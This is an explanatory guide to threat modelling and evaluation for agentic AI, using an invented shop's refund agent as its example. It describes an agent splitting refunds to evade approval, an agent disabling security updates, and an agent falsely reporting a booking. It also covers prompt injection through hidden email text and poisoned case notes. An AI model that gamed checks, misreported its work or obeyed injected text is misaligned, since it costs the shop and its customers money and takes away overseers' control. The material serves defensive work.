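# Threat Models, Compliance Matrices and Evaluation Documents for Releasing Agentic AI Systems

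## What the three documents are and how they fit together

An agentic AI system is a language model joined to tools, data, memory and permissions so that it can take actions over several steps. A program that reads a customer's complaint, finds the order and refunds the customer is agentic, but a chatbot that drafts a reply for an employee to read is not. Before releasing an agentic system, its developer should be able to show what could go wrong, what the system must therefore do or never do, and what happened in testing.

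The threat model records what the system is, what it can affect, what could go wrong and what the developer does about it. The compliance matrix is a table with a row for each requirement, linking it to the reason for it and the proof that it is met. The evaluation methodology specifies, before testing starts, what the testers will test, how, how often, and what counts as a pass.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from the Singapore government agency IMDA, acknowledges that there is no settled boundary between chatbots and agents. For a release decision, the most useful distinction is whether the system can change anything outside itself. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that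 gives it tools, and its questions cover only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) makes the same distinction, because errors in such systems spread into records, workflows and later decisions.

Stricter definitions exist for other purposes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, left out agents that serve a single domain. It would exclude a customer-service agent, even though such an agent can move money.

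### The refund agent

An invented online shop, used here as an example, wants to have an agent handle its customer-service email. The shop rents a model from an outside developer rather than training one, and writes its own harness, which is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and runs its steps.

The agent's inputs are the shop's order records, a page of instructions that contains the refund policy, and customers' emails, including anything pasted or attached. It has four tools. One can read any order in the shop's database but not edit it. Another issues a refund for a given order number and amount. The other two send an email reply and pass a case to an employee. Refunds of up to 200 euros go through automatically, and larger ones need an employee's approval.

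The agent has limited memory. While a case is open, the harness keeps the email thread in the model's context. When the case closes, the agent writes a short note, which the harness loads the next time that customer emails.

The agent affects people besides the customer waiting for an answer. Other customers' orders are in the same database, and some orders include the name and address of a gift recipient who has never dealt with the shop. Employees approve the larger refunds and take over the cases the agent passes to them, and the shop's owners pay for all of it.

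IMDA describes an agent on two scales, action-space and autonomy. Action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. At the refund agent's level, the agent works alone and a human approves only critical steps. One of the framework's examples of such a step is a payment above a set amount.

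Suppose the shop raises the limit from 200 to 2,000 euros. The largest refund the agent can make on its own is now ten times what it was, even though the model and its developer's published test scores are the same.

### Why a model's test scores are not enough

It is easy to see why permissions such as spending limits matter. The harness also matters, more than most people would guess.

The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that the player has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results for one OpenAI model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At its maximum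 effort setting, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the alternative. At its low effort setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the alternative.

OpenAI had made a similar claim about an earlier model in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the gain to retaining reasoning and condensing conversations. The claim deserves some suspicion because OpenAI was explaining away its own low scores, but the foundation's later measurements on the newer model are consistent with it.

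These results come from puzzle games, so they don't show how much a harness would change the way an agent handles refunds. They do show that a score depends on the harness as well as the model. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) says that what people report as a model score is really a model-plus-harness score. Anthropic, which sells models and also builds agents on them, uses the same convention in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, where evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

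The refund agent's harness determines how much of a long email thread reaches the model, whether the old case note is included, and what happens when the order database fails to respond. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists recovery logic for such failures, memory, and the tool interface among the reasons to evaluate the complete system.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping of 262 papers on validating agents, that testing every part separately isn't enough, because failures often arise from the way planner, memory, tools and people interact. The shop could confirm that the lookup tool finds orders and that the refund tool pays the right amount, and still not know whether the agent looks up the order before it pays, which only a complete run would show. Their argument rests mostly on how agents are structured,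 and they acknowledge that supporting evidence from deployed agents remains scarce. They would keep component tests for the parts that behave predictably, like the refund tool's arithmetic.

### The chain from a rule to a decision

The three documents connect through a chain:

**threat or rule → requirement → control → test → evidence → decision**

A chain can start from something that could go wrong, which the threat model records, or from an existing rule, such as a law, a contract or a company policy. The shop's refund policy is one such rule, and its chain is simple to follow to the end.

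A requirement states what the system must do or never do, in words that somebody can check. For example, the policy that an employee approves any refund above 200 euros becomes the requirement that the system must never issue a refund of more than 200 euros unless an employee has approved it. Whoever writes this requirement will notice that the policy leaves open whether the limit applies per payment, per order or per customer. A person at a service desk would use common sense or ask a colleague, but a tester needs a written answer.

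The next step is to choose a control, a measure that enforces the requirement. The shop could put the limit in the model's instructions, or build it into the refund tool so that the tool rejects any larger amount without an approval on file. For higher-risk actions, IMDA favours fixed system-level safeguards over instructions in a prompt.

The choice of control changes the test. If the limit exists only in the instructions, the testers need many runs over many kinds of email to find out how reliably the model follows them. If the tool enforces the limit, they can check most of it with a few direct calls using amounts above and below 200 euros. Complete runs are then mainly useful for seeing what the agent does after the tool refuses a call.

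Anthropic's illustrative test for a support agent is close to what the shop needs. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, and send a confirmation, and afterwards the records must show a processed refund. Checking the records matters because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The shop's testers should therefore check the payment records rather than rely on the agent's email to the customer. Before testing, they also need to set an acceptance criterion, which is the result the test must reach for the requirement to count as met. Here it could be zero unapproved payments above 200 euros across all runs.

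Evidence is a stored result, log, review or configuration that supports a claim about one identified version. For this requirement, it would include the payment log from the test runs, the refund tool's settings, and a note of exactly which model, instructions and harness the testers used. Without that note, a reader can't tell which version of the agent produced the log.

The chain ends in a decision to release the agent, hold it back, or release it with less authority, perhaps with a limit of 50 euros. Some risk always remains after the controls, and a named person has to accept or refuse this residual risk. For higher-stakes systems, the developer may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on the evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

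Engineers call the ability to follow these links in both directions traceability. When the shop changes its policy to 150 euros, someone can go from the rule to the tool setting and the test that must change with it. Someone can also trace a failed test back to the promise it puts in doubt. The matrix records the links, the threat model supplies many of the starting points, and the methodology governs the tests. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell developers to use threat models to define their evaluation scenarios.

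Threat modelling comes from security engineering, and the practice of tying each requirement to a test and a stored result comes from safety-critical software, such as that used in medical devices and aircraft. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to treat the security of agents as part of ordinary cyber security, though they also call the relevant standards immature. No single standard prescribes this set of three documents under these names. A company may well have the same content in a risk register, a requirements tool and a test plan, which is fine as long as the links between them work.

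### Who writes, reviews and signs

IMDA outlines how an organisation might divide the work. Senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams set the requirements, build the agent and test it before release. Cybersecurity teams set baseline safeguards and do the threat modelling.

The weakness of this sketch is that the same product team writes the requirements, builds the system and tests it. In one of the framework's case studies, PwC Singapore divides the work among more people for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for whether the agent is appropriate at all, a technology risk team advises on controls, a separate team builds and monitors the agent, and subject specialists check its output.

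The framework doesn't lay down who signs what. For the refund agent, a sensible arrangement would be this:

| Part | Who writes it | Who reviews it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Cybersecurity team, with the product team | Employees who handle refunds today | Product owner |
| Compliance matrix | Product team | Legal and cybersecurity staff | Product owner |
| Evaluation methodology | Testers | Someone who did not build the agent | Head of testing, before the first run |
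| Test results and other evidence | Testers | A second tester, who repeats a sample | Head of testing |
| Release decision | Product owner drafts it | Legal and cybersecurity staff | The executive who answers for refunds |

A small organization won't have all these people. It can combine roles, but different people should build the agent and judge the tests, and the final signature should come from someone with the power to block the release.

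The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This agent has access to a mailbox full of customers' personal details and a tool that pays out money. The 200-euro limit helps, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the task is low-risk. The executive who signs has to make that judgement and should have the reasons in front of them.

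### The model developer and the agent builder

Because the shop didn't make the model, it has a gap in its knowledge that reassigning staff won't fix. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, which safety tests it ran, where the model did badly, and when a new version will replace the old one, but it has never seen the shop's refund tool, order database or policy. The shop knows all of those, but it knows the model only through what the developer publishes and its own tests.

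Many builders are in the shop's position. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), but only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Their count covers published information and what developers told them by email. Some companies may have tested their agents and kept the results private, but then customers and builders further down the line can't use them.

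IMDA divides the supply chain more finely, into model developers, platform providers, tool makers, system providers, deployers and end users, and notes that one organisation can hold several of these roles. The shop is both system provider and deployer. A company that trains a model and builds its own agent on it has both kinds of knowledge in-house, but often in different teams, which then have to make the same handover.

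In January 2026, NIST asked the industry which documentation from upstream developers would help those who build agents to assess their security, and which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. Until there is a settled answer on what the model developer should hand over, the builder has to negotiate. IMDA suggests contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and disclosures about capabilities and data handling. Where the supplier won't provide enough, it suggests restricting what the agent may do. For the shop, that could mean a lower refund limit, or a lookup tool that finds only the orders of the customer who wrote in.

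So the shop writes all three documents, using material from the model developer as one input. The developer's test results can support a row in the matrix about the model's general behaviour, but not the row about the 200-euro limit, because the developer has never tested the model with the shop's refund tool attached.

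## The threat model

The shop's threat model describes the agent in plain terms before it lists the threats. The order matters because most threats follow from ordinary facts, such as who can edit the refund policy or whose orders the lookup tool can read. A team that starts with the threats will mostly write down attacks it has already heard of.

### Scope, data flows and assets

The scope states what the agent is for, which version the document covers and what the document leaves out. The refund agent answers emails about existing orders. It doesn't take phone calls, change delivery addresses or settle legal complaints. The screen on which employees approve larger refunds is in scope, because a careless approval costs the shop money. The payment company's internal systems are out of scope.

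*Templates*, a set of forms in a threat-modelling playbook from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, puts exclusions in the one-page summary for executives. That is a good place for them, since an executive who doesn't see them will assume the document covers everything. The scope should also include uses that the shop doesn't want but can foresee, such as customers asking the agent for product advice or haggling with it.

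Next comes a data-flow diagram, which is a drawing of the people, programs and data stores involved, with arrows for whatever passes between them. For the refund agent, the arrows follow a case:

1. A customer's email arrives in the shop's mailbox.
2. The harness adds the policy page and any old case note, and sends everything to the model on the supplier's servers.
3. The model returns a tool call, such as a request to look up an order.
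4. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's context.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the agent has replied or passed the case to an employee.
6. The harness saves the new case note.

A drawing of this shows that customers' personal details leave the shop at step 2. It also shows that the shop's own instructions reach the model in the same stream of text as a stranger's words. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent risks, describes reliably telling the two apart as a primary security challenge.

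The assets are whatever the shop would regret losing: money, customers' personal details, gift recipients' addresses, the credentials that the tools use, the policy page and the logs. Customers can lose money too, if the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, from the same OWASP playbook, has teams follow each asset from creation to deletion. This is tedious, but it reveals copies of the asset. For example, a gift recipient's address starts in the order database. After one lookup it is also in the model's context, and it may end up in the case note and the log.

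### Inputs and tools

For every input, the document records who can write to it and how far the agent should trust it.

| Input | Who can write to it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy page | Two named employees | Trusted as instructions |
| Customer's email, with quoted text and attachments | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Order record | The shop's software, but customers type the gift message and delivery note | Mixed |
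| Old case note | The agent, summarising earlier emails | Untrusted |
| Response from the refund tool | The payment company | Trusted as data, never as instructions |

A customer can type anything into an order's gift message, and the agent may read it months later. The order record is the easiest to mistake for safe because it sits in the shop's own database.

The tools need a similar table, with a column for whether the shop can undo what the tool does.

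| Tool | Permission | Can the shop undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Reads any order | Reading changes nothing, but details that leave in an email are gone |
| Refund | Pays up to 200 euros without approval | Only if the customer gives the money back |
| Email reply | Writes to the customer | No |
| Pass to an employee | Adds a case to the queue | Yes, at the cost of the employee's time |

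*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Doing this for the refund agent shows that the 200-euro limit restrains only one of its four tools. The limit would not stop the agent from emailing a customer's new address to a violent former partner, because that involves no money, and nobody could take the email back.

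### Identities, memory and other agents

Each tool needs a credential for the system behind it. Running all the tools under an existing staff account would be simplest, but then the log couldn't show whether an employee or the agent had issued a refund.

NIST addressed this problem in October 2026 with ten tenets, set out in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets give every agent its own accountable identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

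For the shop, this means giving the agent its own account and a separate credential for each tool. The lookup credential could work only while a case is open, and only for orders belonging to the customer who wrote in. If an email led the agent to look up someone else's order, the lookup would then fail.

Security engineers call this problem the confused deputy, where someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for them. Biometric Update reports that preventing it requires combining several of the tenets, and that NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. The shop may have to write some of these checks itself.

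The timing of the checks also matters. In one hypothetical scenario from the joint guidance, a support agent relies on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a third-party scheduling component uses the agent to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The refund agent's harness should therefore check who owns an order at every lookup, not just when the case opens.

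Customers also have identities, but these are easy to fake. Anyone can forge a sender's address, and an attacker may find an order number on a discarded parcel label.

The document records what the agent writes to memory, who can influence it, when the harness loads it again and when somebody deletes it. Google warns that malicious text stored in memory can keep affecting the agent, and that memory can leak between users. The case notes are vulnerable to the first danger. Suppose a customer writes that an employee promised her refunds without returns. The agent puts the promise in its note, and in the next case the harness loads the promise as part of the shop's own records.

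The entry for other agents is "none", which is still worth recording so that a later reader can see somebody considered the question. Some customers will have AI assistants write their emails, and the shop can treat those emails like any others. If the shop later adds an agent for stock or billing, it will have to revisit this part of the document.

### Trust boundaries and assumptions

A trust boundary is a point where content or authority passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, includes among trust boundaries the steps from outside content to the model's context, from memory to a new session, and from agent to tool. The refund agent has all three, and two more where data goes to the model supplier and where a case goes to an employee.

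The *Templates* form for a boundary covers how the parties prove who they are, what authorises the crossing, whether anything checks the content, and whether there is a log. For the refund agent, content checks differ greatly between incoming emails and outgoing calls to the refund tool. A filter can look for suspicious text in the emails, but no fixed rule will separate complaints from disguised instructions in every one. The refund tool receives an order number and an amount, and ordinary code can check both, so the firmest controls belong on those calls.

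The boundary with the employee is easy to neglect. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, an email that has misled the agent will mislead the employee too. The screen should show the customer's email and the order record.

The description ends with assumptions, which are claims the team relies on but hasn't confirmed. *Templates* requires each one to be specific enough for someone to prove it false. Its form has fields for the reason behind the assumption, the consequence if it is wrong and the way to check it. It has no field for an owner, although the forms for mitigations and residual risks do. The shop should add an owner field, because the checks are unlikely to happen without one.

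| Assumption | Owner | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Refunds go only to the payment method used for the order | Payments engineer | Try to send a test refund to another account |
| A2. Only two employees can edit the policy page | Head of customer service | Review the access list |
| A3. The harness loads a case note only for the customer it concerns | Harness developer | Open cases for two test customers and inspect the context |
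| A4. The supplier gives notice before it replaces the model | Product owner | Read the contract, and compare the reported model version each day |

If A1 holds, a thief needs an order of their own to get any money out of the agent. Otherwise, one successful trick could extract refunds for every order in the database.

### Four sources of harm

Quite different events can end with the agent making a payment it shouldn't have made.

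An outside attacker makes the system do something it wasn't built to do, for instance by hiding text in an email. A misusing user lies to the system without tampering with it, for instance by writing that a parcel didn't come when it did. An honest error involves no bad intent, as when the agent mistakes the price of the whole order for the price of one item.

The agent may also do something nobody told it to do. If its instructions stress closing cases quickly and approvals take a day, it could split a 300-euro refund into two payments of 150 euros to avoid the wait. The joint guidance calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, and gives the example of an agent that has to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

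The US agencies also distinguish attacks from uninstructed actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that their definition of a control incident treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed.

Keeping all four apart is useful because they need different defences and tests. A filter for hidden text won't stop a lying customer, and a fraud check won't catch a misread price. Testers can measure honest errors by running many ordinary emails through the agent, but to see whether it takes shortcuts, they have to create cases where a shortcut would help. Google's map groups errors and misaligned behaviour together as accidental "rogue actions", which is reasonable on a map but would obscure the difference between them in a test plan.

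Published collections of attacks won't supply a complete list of threats either. Truong-Le and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary model errors because their subject was malicious attacks. A shop that copied its threats from such a review would miss wrong amounts, which may well be the problem it sees most.

### Finding threats with STRIDE, MAESTRO and the OWASP list

To find threats, a team goes through the diagram and asks what could go wrong at each boundary and each tool. Employees who handle refunds should take part, because they know the tricks customers already try. A threat-modeling method gives the team a set of prompts for this discussion, so the result depends less on who attends.

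STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for conventional software, lists six kinds of threat to look for: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the refund agent, spoofing could be someone writing in another customer's name, and tampering could be a false claim that ends up in a case note. Repudiation means denying that something happened, such as a customer denying that they received a parcel. Information disclosure could expose the gift recipients' addresses, and denial of service could be a flood of long emails that runs up the model bill. Elevation of privilege includes a customer getting the agent to use the refund tool on their behalf.

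MAESTRO is a method for agents in particular. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides a system into seven layers, and the team looks for threats in each layer and then across them. For the shop, they come out like this:

1. **Foundation models:** the rented model
2. **Data operations:** order records, policy page and case notes
3. **Agent frameworks:** the harness and its tools
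4. **Deployment and infrastructure:** the servers and stored credentials
5. **Evaluation and observability:** the logs and the approval screen
6. **Security and compliance:** permissions and legal duties
7. **Agent ecosystem:** customers, employees and outside companies

The layers cover issues that the six security words don't, such as whether employees can keep up with the approvals. They also cover many that don't apply to a shop, such as the manipulated agent marketplaces and pricing models in Huang's seventh layer. For the sixth, he lists only threats to AI agents that work as security tools, and the shop has no such agents. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* covers permissions, separation of duties and the handling of secrets in that layer, which is far more useful here. Because the two sources define the layer differently, two teams could both report that they had used MAESTRO but have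 looked for different things.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a checklist with ten headings: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. A team can work through it in an afternoon. The refund agent runs no code of its own and talks to no other agents, so the team can quickly rule out unexpected code execution and insecure communication between agents, and should write down why.

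The table shows how well the three methods perform against eight threats to the refund agent. Another team might fill in some of the cells differently.

| Threat | Source of harm | STRIDE | MAESTRO | OWASP Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1. A customer falsely reports a missing parcel | Misusing user | Repudiation | No clear prompt | No clear prompt |
| T2. Someone poses as a customer and learns their address | Outside attacker | Spoofing, information disclosure | Identity spoofing, layer 7 | Identity and privilege abuse |
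| T3. Text hidden in an email makes the agent issue a refund that is not owed | Outside attacker | Elevation of privilege | Prompt injection, layer 1 | Goal hijacking |
| T4. A false claim in an old case note wins a later refund | Outside attacker | Tampering | Memory poisoning, layer 2 | Poisoned memory |
| T5. The agent misreads an order and refunds the wrong amount | Honest error | No clear prompt | Hallucination, layer 1 | No clear prompt |
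| T6. The refund tool times out, the agent tries again and the shop pays twice | Honest error | No clear prompt | No clear prompt | Tool misuse, loosely |
| T7. The agent splits a refund to avoid approval | Uninstructed action | No clear prompt | Workflow bypass, layer 3 | Rogue agents, loosely |
| T8. An overworked employee approves whatever the agent suggests | Honest error | No clear prompt | Reviewer capacity, layer 5 | Exploited human trust |

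All three methods cover the hidden text. The two newer methods do not cover the everyday fraud in T1. STRIDE does, but it covers none of the last four rows. The MAESTRO playbook uses a separate OWASP list of threats, numbered T1 to T15, on which T3 is an identity threat. A prefix on the shop's own numbers would prevent a mix-up.

For harm without an attacker, the joint guidance points to System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. For each action the system can take, the analyst asks when it would be harmful to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong moment, or stop it too early or too late. For the refund tool, this analysis identifies a payment that nobody owes, a payment made before the agent has looked up the order, and a second payment after a timeout. It also identifies a harm missing from the eight rows, a customer who never gets the refund they are owed.

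### Whether agents need a replacement for STRIDE

Huang argues for a new method on the grounds that STRIDE "needs significant augmentation" before it works for agents. He says it doesn't cover attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and handles autonomous behaviour and groups of agents poorly. He bases his argument on the STRIDE categories themselves, and he has his own method to promote.

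*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories and redefines each one for AI. Tampering becomes poisoning data or models, information disclosure becomes recovering training data through repeated queries, and elevation of privilege becomes getting past a model's safety training.

This adaptation suits the refund agent rather badly. The shop trains no model, so poisoned training data is mostly its supplier's problem. The old meanings still apply, because people can pose as customers and plant false claims in case notes. A team that replaced the old meanings with the new ones would lose T2 and T4, so it should keep the old meanings and add the new ones.

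The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Huang allows for adapting the existing categories. A team can find T3 under elevation of privilege if its diagram marks the boundary where the text of an email can carry authority into the system. A new category may not help a team whose diagram omits that boundary. Some of the supposedly new problems are also old. NIST describes many of the identity problems of agents as the same issues that have plagued identity management for decades.

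Huang's claim that STRIDE is insufficient is weak for attacks, but it holds for unpredictable behaviour such as errors and uninstructed actions. All six STRIDE categories describe something a person does to a system, and nobody is doing anything to the refund agent when it pays twice or splits a payment. Stretching "tampering" to cover a misread price would make the word useless. A shop with one agent and four tools could reasonably use STRIDE on a good diagram and apply the STPA questions to each tool and to the approval step. MAESTRO's extra layers become more worthwhile once there are several agents.

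### Ranking by likelihood and severity

The shop can't deal with every threat before release, so it has to rank them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use a common scheme in which the team scores each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low.

Multiplying likelihood by impact sorts a long list of threats quickly, but the scores can mislead. A catastrophic threat with the lowest likelihood scores 1 × 5 = 5, which puts it in the low band with minor threats. The shop should separately review any threat with an impact score of 5, whatever its combined score.

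*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* ranks mitigations by a formula that divides by the cost of the fix. This ranking is sensible for planning a month's work, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent is safe to release, because the fix for a serious threat ranks lower if it is expensive.

Testers can measure the likelihood of honest errors as a rate. If the agent gets 3 amounts wrong in 1,000 realistic emails, the shop can expect roughly 3 in the next 1,000, as long as the emails stay similar.

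This reasoning fails for attackers because they choose the emails. An attacker can try 500 wordings, find one that works and keep sending it. The number of people who try depends on what they stand to gain, so it changes when the shop raises its limit or when someone posts a working trick on a forum. There is no history of attacks to count before release, and a month with no detected attacks afterwards may mean only that nobody has found the weakness, or that somebody has and the shop hasn't noticed.

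An attack with a low success rate is still a risk if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The STRIDE-AI case study shows how a likelihood score can understate the risk from repeated attempts. After Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz added defences to a test chatbot, the success rate of their attacks fell from 80% to 15%, and they lowered the likelihood score from 4 to 2. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at 15% each would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, the same rate as a single attempt before the defences were added. In practice, similar wordings tend to fail together, but an attacker can vary the wording and reuse whatever works.

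For attacks, the shop does better to assume that people will try and to rank each attack by what it would cost if it succeeded. If the agent can issue 300 refunds a day of up to 200 euros each, and an employee checks the payments every morning, an attack could cost 300 × 200 = 60,000 euros before the next check. A daily cap on refunds would limit that loss to 2,000 euros if set at that amount, and the shop can set a cap without knowing how many thieves there are.

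### The entry for T3

The threat card in *Templates* has fields for most of what the shop needs to record about a threat. The shop adds fields for the source of harm, the assumptions behind the entry and the requirements that follow from it. It takes the last two rows from the playbook's form for residual risk.

| Field | Entry for T3 |
|---|---|
| Name | Text hidden in an email makes the agent issue a refund that is not owed |
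| Source of harm | Outside attacker |
| Description | The sender adds text that a person would not notice. The agent treats it as an instruction from the shop and calls the refund tool |
| Categories | STRIDE: elevation of privilege. MAESTRO: layer 1. OWASP: goal hijacking |
| Boundaries crossed | Email to context, model to refund tool |
| What the attacker needs | An email account and an order of their own |
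| Difficulty | Low |
| Impact | Up to 200 euros per payment, and up to 60,000 euros a day without a daily cap |
| Severity | High, or medium with a daily cap |
| Likelihood | Likely, because attempts are cheap and success pays cash |
| Existing control | The 200-euro limit |
| Proposed controls | The refund tool checks for a logged return or a lost parcel, the shop sets a daily cap, and an employee handles claims that the tool cannot check |
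| Assumptions | A1 |
| Requirements | R7 and R8 in the compliance matrix |
| Residual risk | Open until testing. The executive who answers for refunds accepts or refuses it |
| Review | Every quarter, and after a successful attack or any change to the model, the tools or the limit |

An attack tree helps with the row on controls. The team writes the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath. T3 succeeds only if all four of its conditions hold: the hidden text reaches the model, the model treats it as an instruction, the tool accepts the call, and nobody stops the payment in time.

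As with the 200-euro limit, a check in the refund tool is more reliable than an instruction to the model, because it works even when the hidden text fully controls the agent's behaviour. The tool issues a refund only if the warehouse has logged a return or the carrier has lost the parcel.

But the check can't confirm or refute a claim that the shop's records don't cover, such as a customer writing that a vase arrived broken. The shop can send all such claims to an employee, which gives up a good part of the savings, or let the agent decide the small ones and accept some loss. The executive who signs needs to see that choice, which an entry like "prompt injection: mitigated" would hide.

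### How many threats a method misses

Anyone who signs a threat model will want to know which threats it misses. A proper answer requires an experiment in which experts agree on the real threats to a system and several teams then apply a threat modeling method to it without seeing the experts' list. The experiment measures recall, the share of the real threats that a team found, and precision, the share of the team's threats that were real.

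The STRIDE-AI case study covers a subject similar to the refund agent, but it measured neither. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small and old model by 2026 standards. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five groups, ran each three times, and had two reviewers judge the responses. They then stripped markup from the retrieved documents, put delimiters around the retrieved text, and tested again.

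The fall from 80% to 15% suggests that these defences helped against these prompts. It doesn't show that the method finds more threats than plain STRIDE would, since no other team tried plain STRIDE on the same chatbot. The method identified injected text in emails as a critical risk, but most security teams would have done so without it. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content, all of which are much less serious than paying out money. The percentages look rounded, because 85% of 30 runs would be 25.5 runs. The two researchers acknowledge that they studied a single sandbox case and that scores may vary between analysts.

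There is more evidence about controls, though it is patchy. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards from 98 sources, and found 660 links the sources made between a safeguard and an attack. Only 278 of these links (42%) came with a direct assessment of whether the safeguard worked against that attack, and strong protection was uncommon. So when the shop copies a recommended control into a threat entry, there is a fair chance that nobody has tested it against that threat. The shop shouldn't rate the control as highly effective until its own testers have tried it.

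The shop has no expert list to compare with, but it can roughly estimate how many threats it has missed by having two people look for them separately. If one finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so perhaps 5 are missing. The estimate assumes that the two people find threats independently. If both use the same checklist, they will miss the same threats and the estimate will be too low. A security engineer with STRIDE and an employee who has spent years dealing with refund fraud would make a better pair than two engineers.

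A language model could serve as a cheap third analyst. *Templates* supplies a disclaimer for threat models made this way. It warns of errors, omissions and fabricated content, and requires review by a qualified security professional. The length of the model's list is a poor measure of its quality. The reviewer should check every threat the model adds against the diagram and remove any that depends on a tool, data store or other agent that the shop doesn't have.

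## What laws and standards ask for

The shop wrote its threat model to learn what could go wrong, and no AI law required it to. The laws that require something like the three documents apply to companies that train the largest models and to systems with sensitive uses such as hiring. A builder not covered by these laws should still know them, because a small change to an agent can bring it within their scope, and because business customers or insurers may insist on a standard that the law doesn't require.

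### Whom the rules bind

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and the EU has rules for the largest general-purpose models. These laws and rules apply to the company that trains the model. Most builders, like the shop, rent their model, so the laws and rules will affect them only as customers of that company.

The EU AI Act also regulates systems, and it makes their builders responsible. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product-safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential private and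 public services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

The refund agent fits neither description. The "essential private services" part of the list covers credit checks and the pricing of life and health insurance, not shops. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also clarifies that a system meant only for service efficiency or automation performs no safety function.

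A small change in how the shop uses the agent could change the answer. If the shop offers payment by instalments and the agent judges who can afford it, the agent is assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list. If managers have the agent rate the employees who take over its cases, it is evaluating workers, which is also on the list.

Dividing a task among several agents probably won't keep a system from being classified as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, from May 2026, extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

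Some parts of the AI Act apply to the refund agent. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A duty to mark machine-generated text may also cover the agent's emails. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, but newer systems get no grace period.

Older laws matter more for this agent. The General Data Protection Regulation requires the shop to protect personal data in proportion to the risk and to test its protections regularly. It also requires an impact assessment when processing the data is likely to put people at high risk. EU consumer law gives online customers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases. An agent that refuses to refund a customer who withdraws in time can put the shop in breach, even if it followed the shop's policy page exactly.

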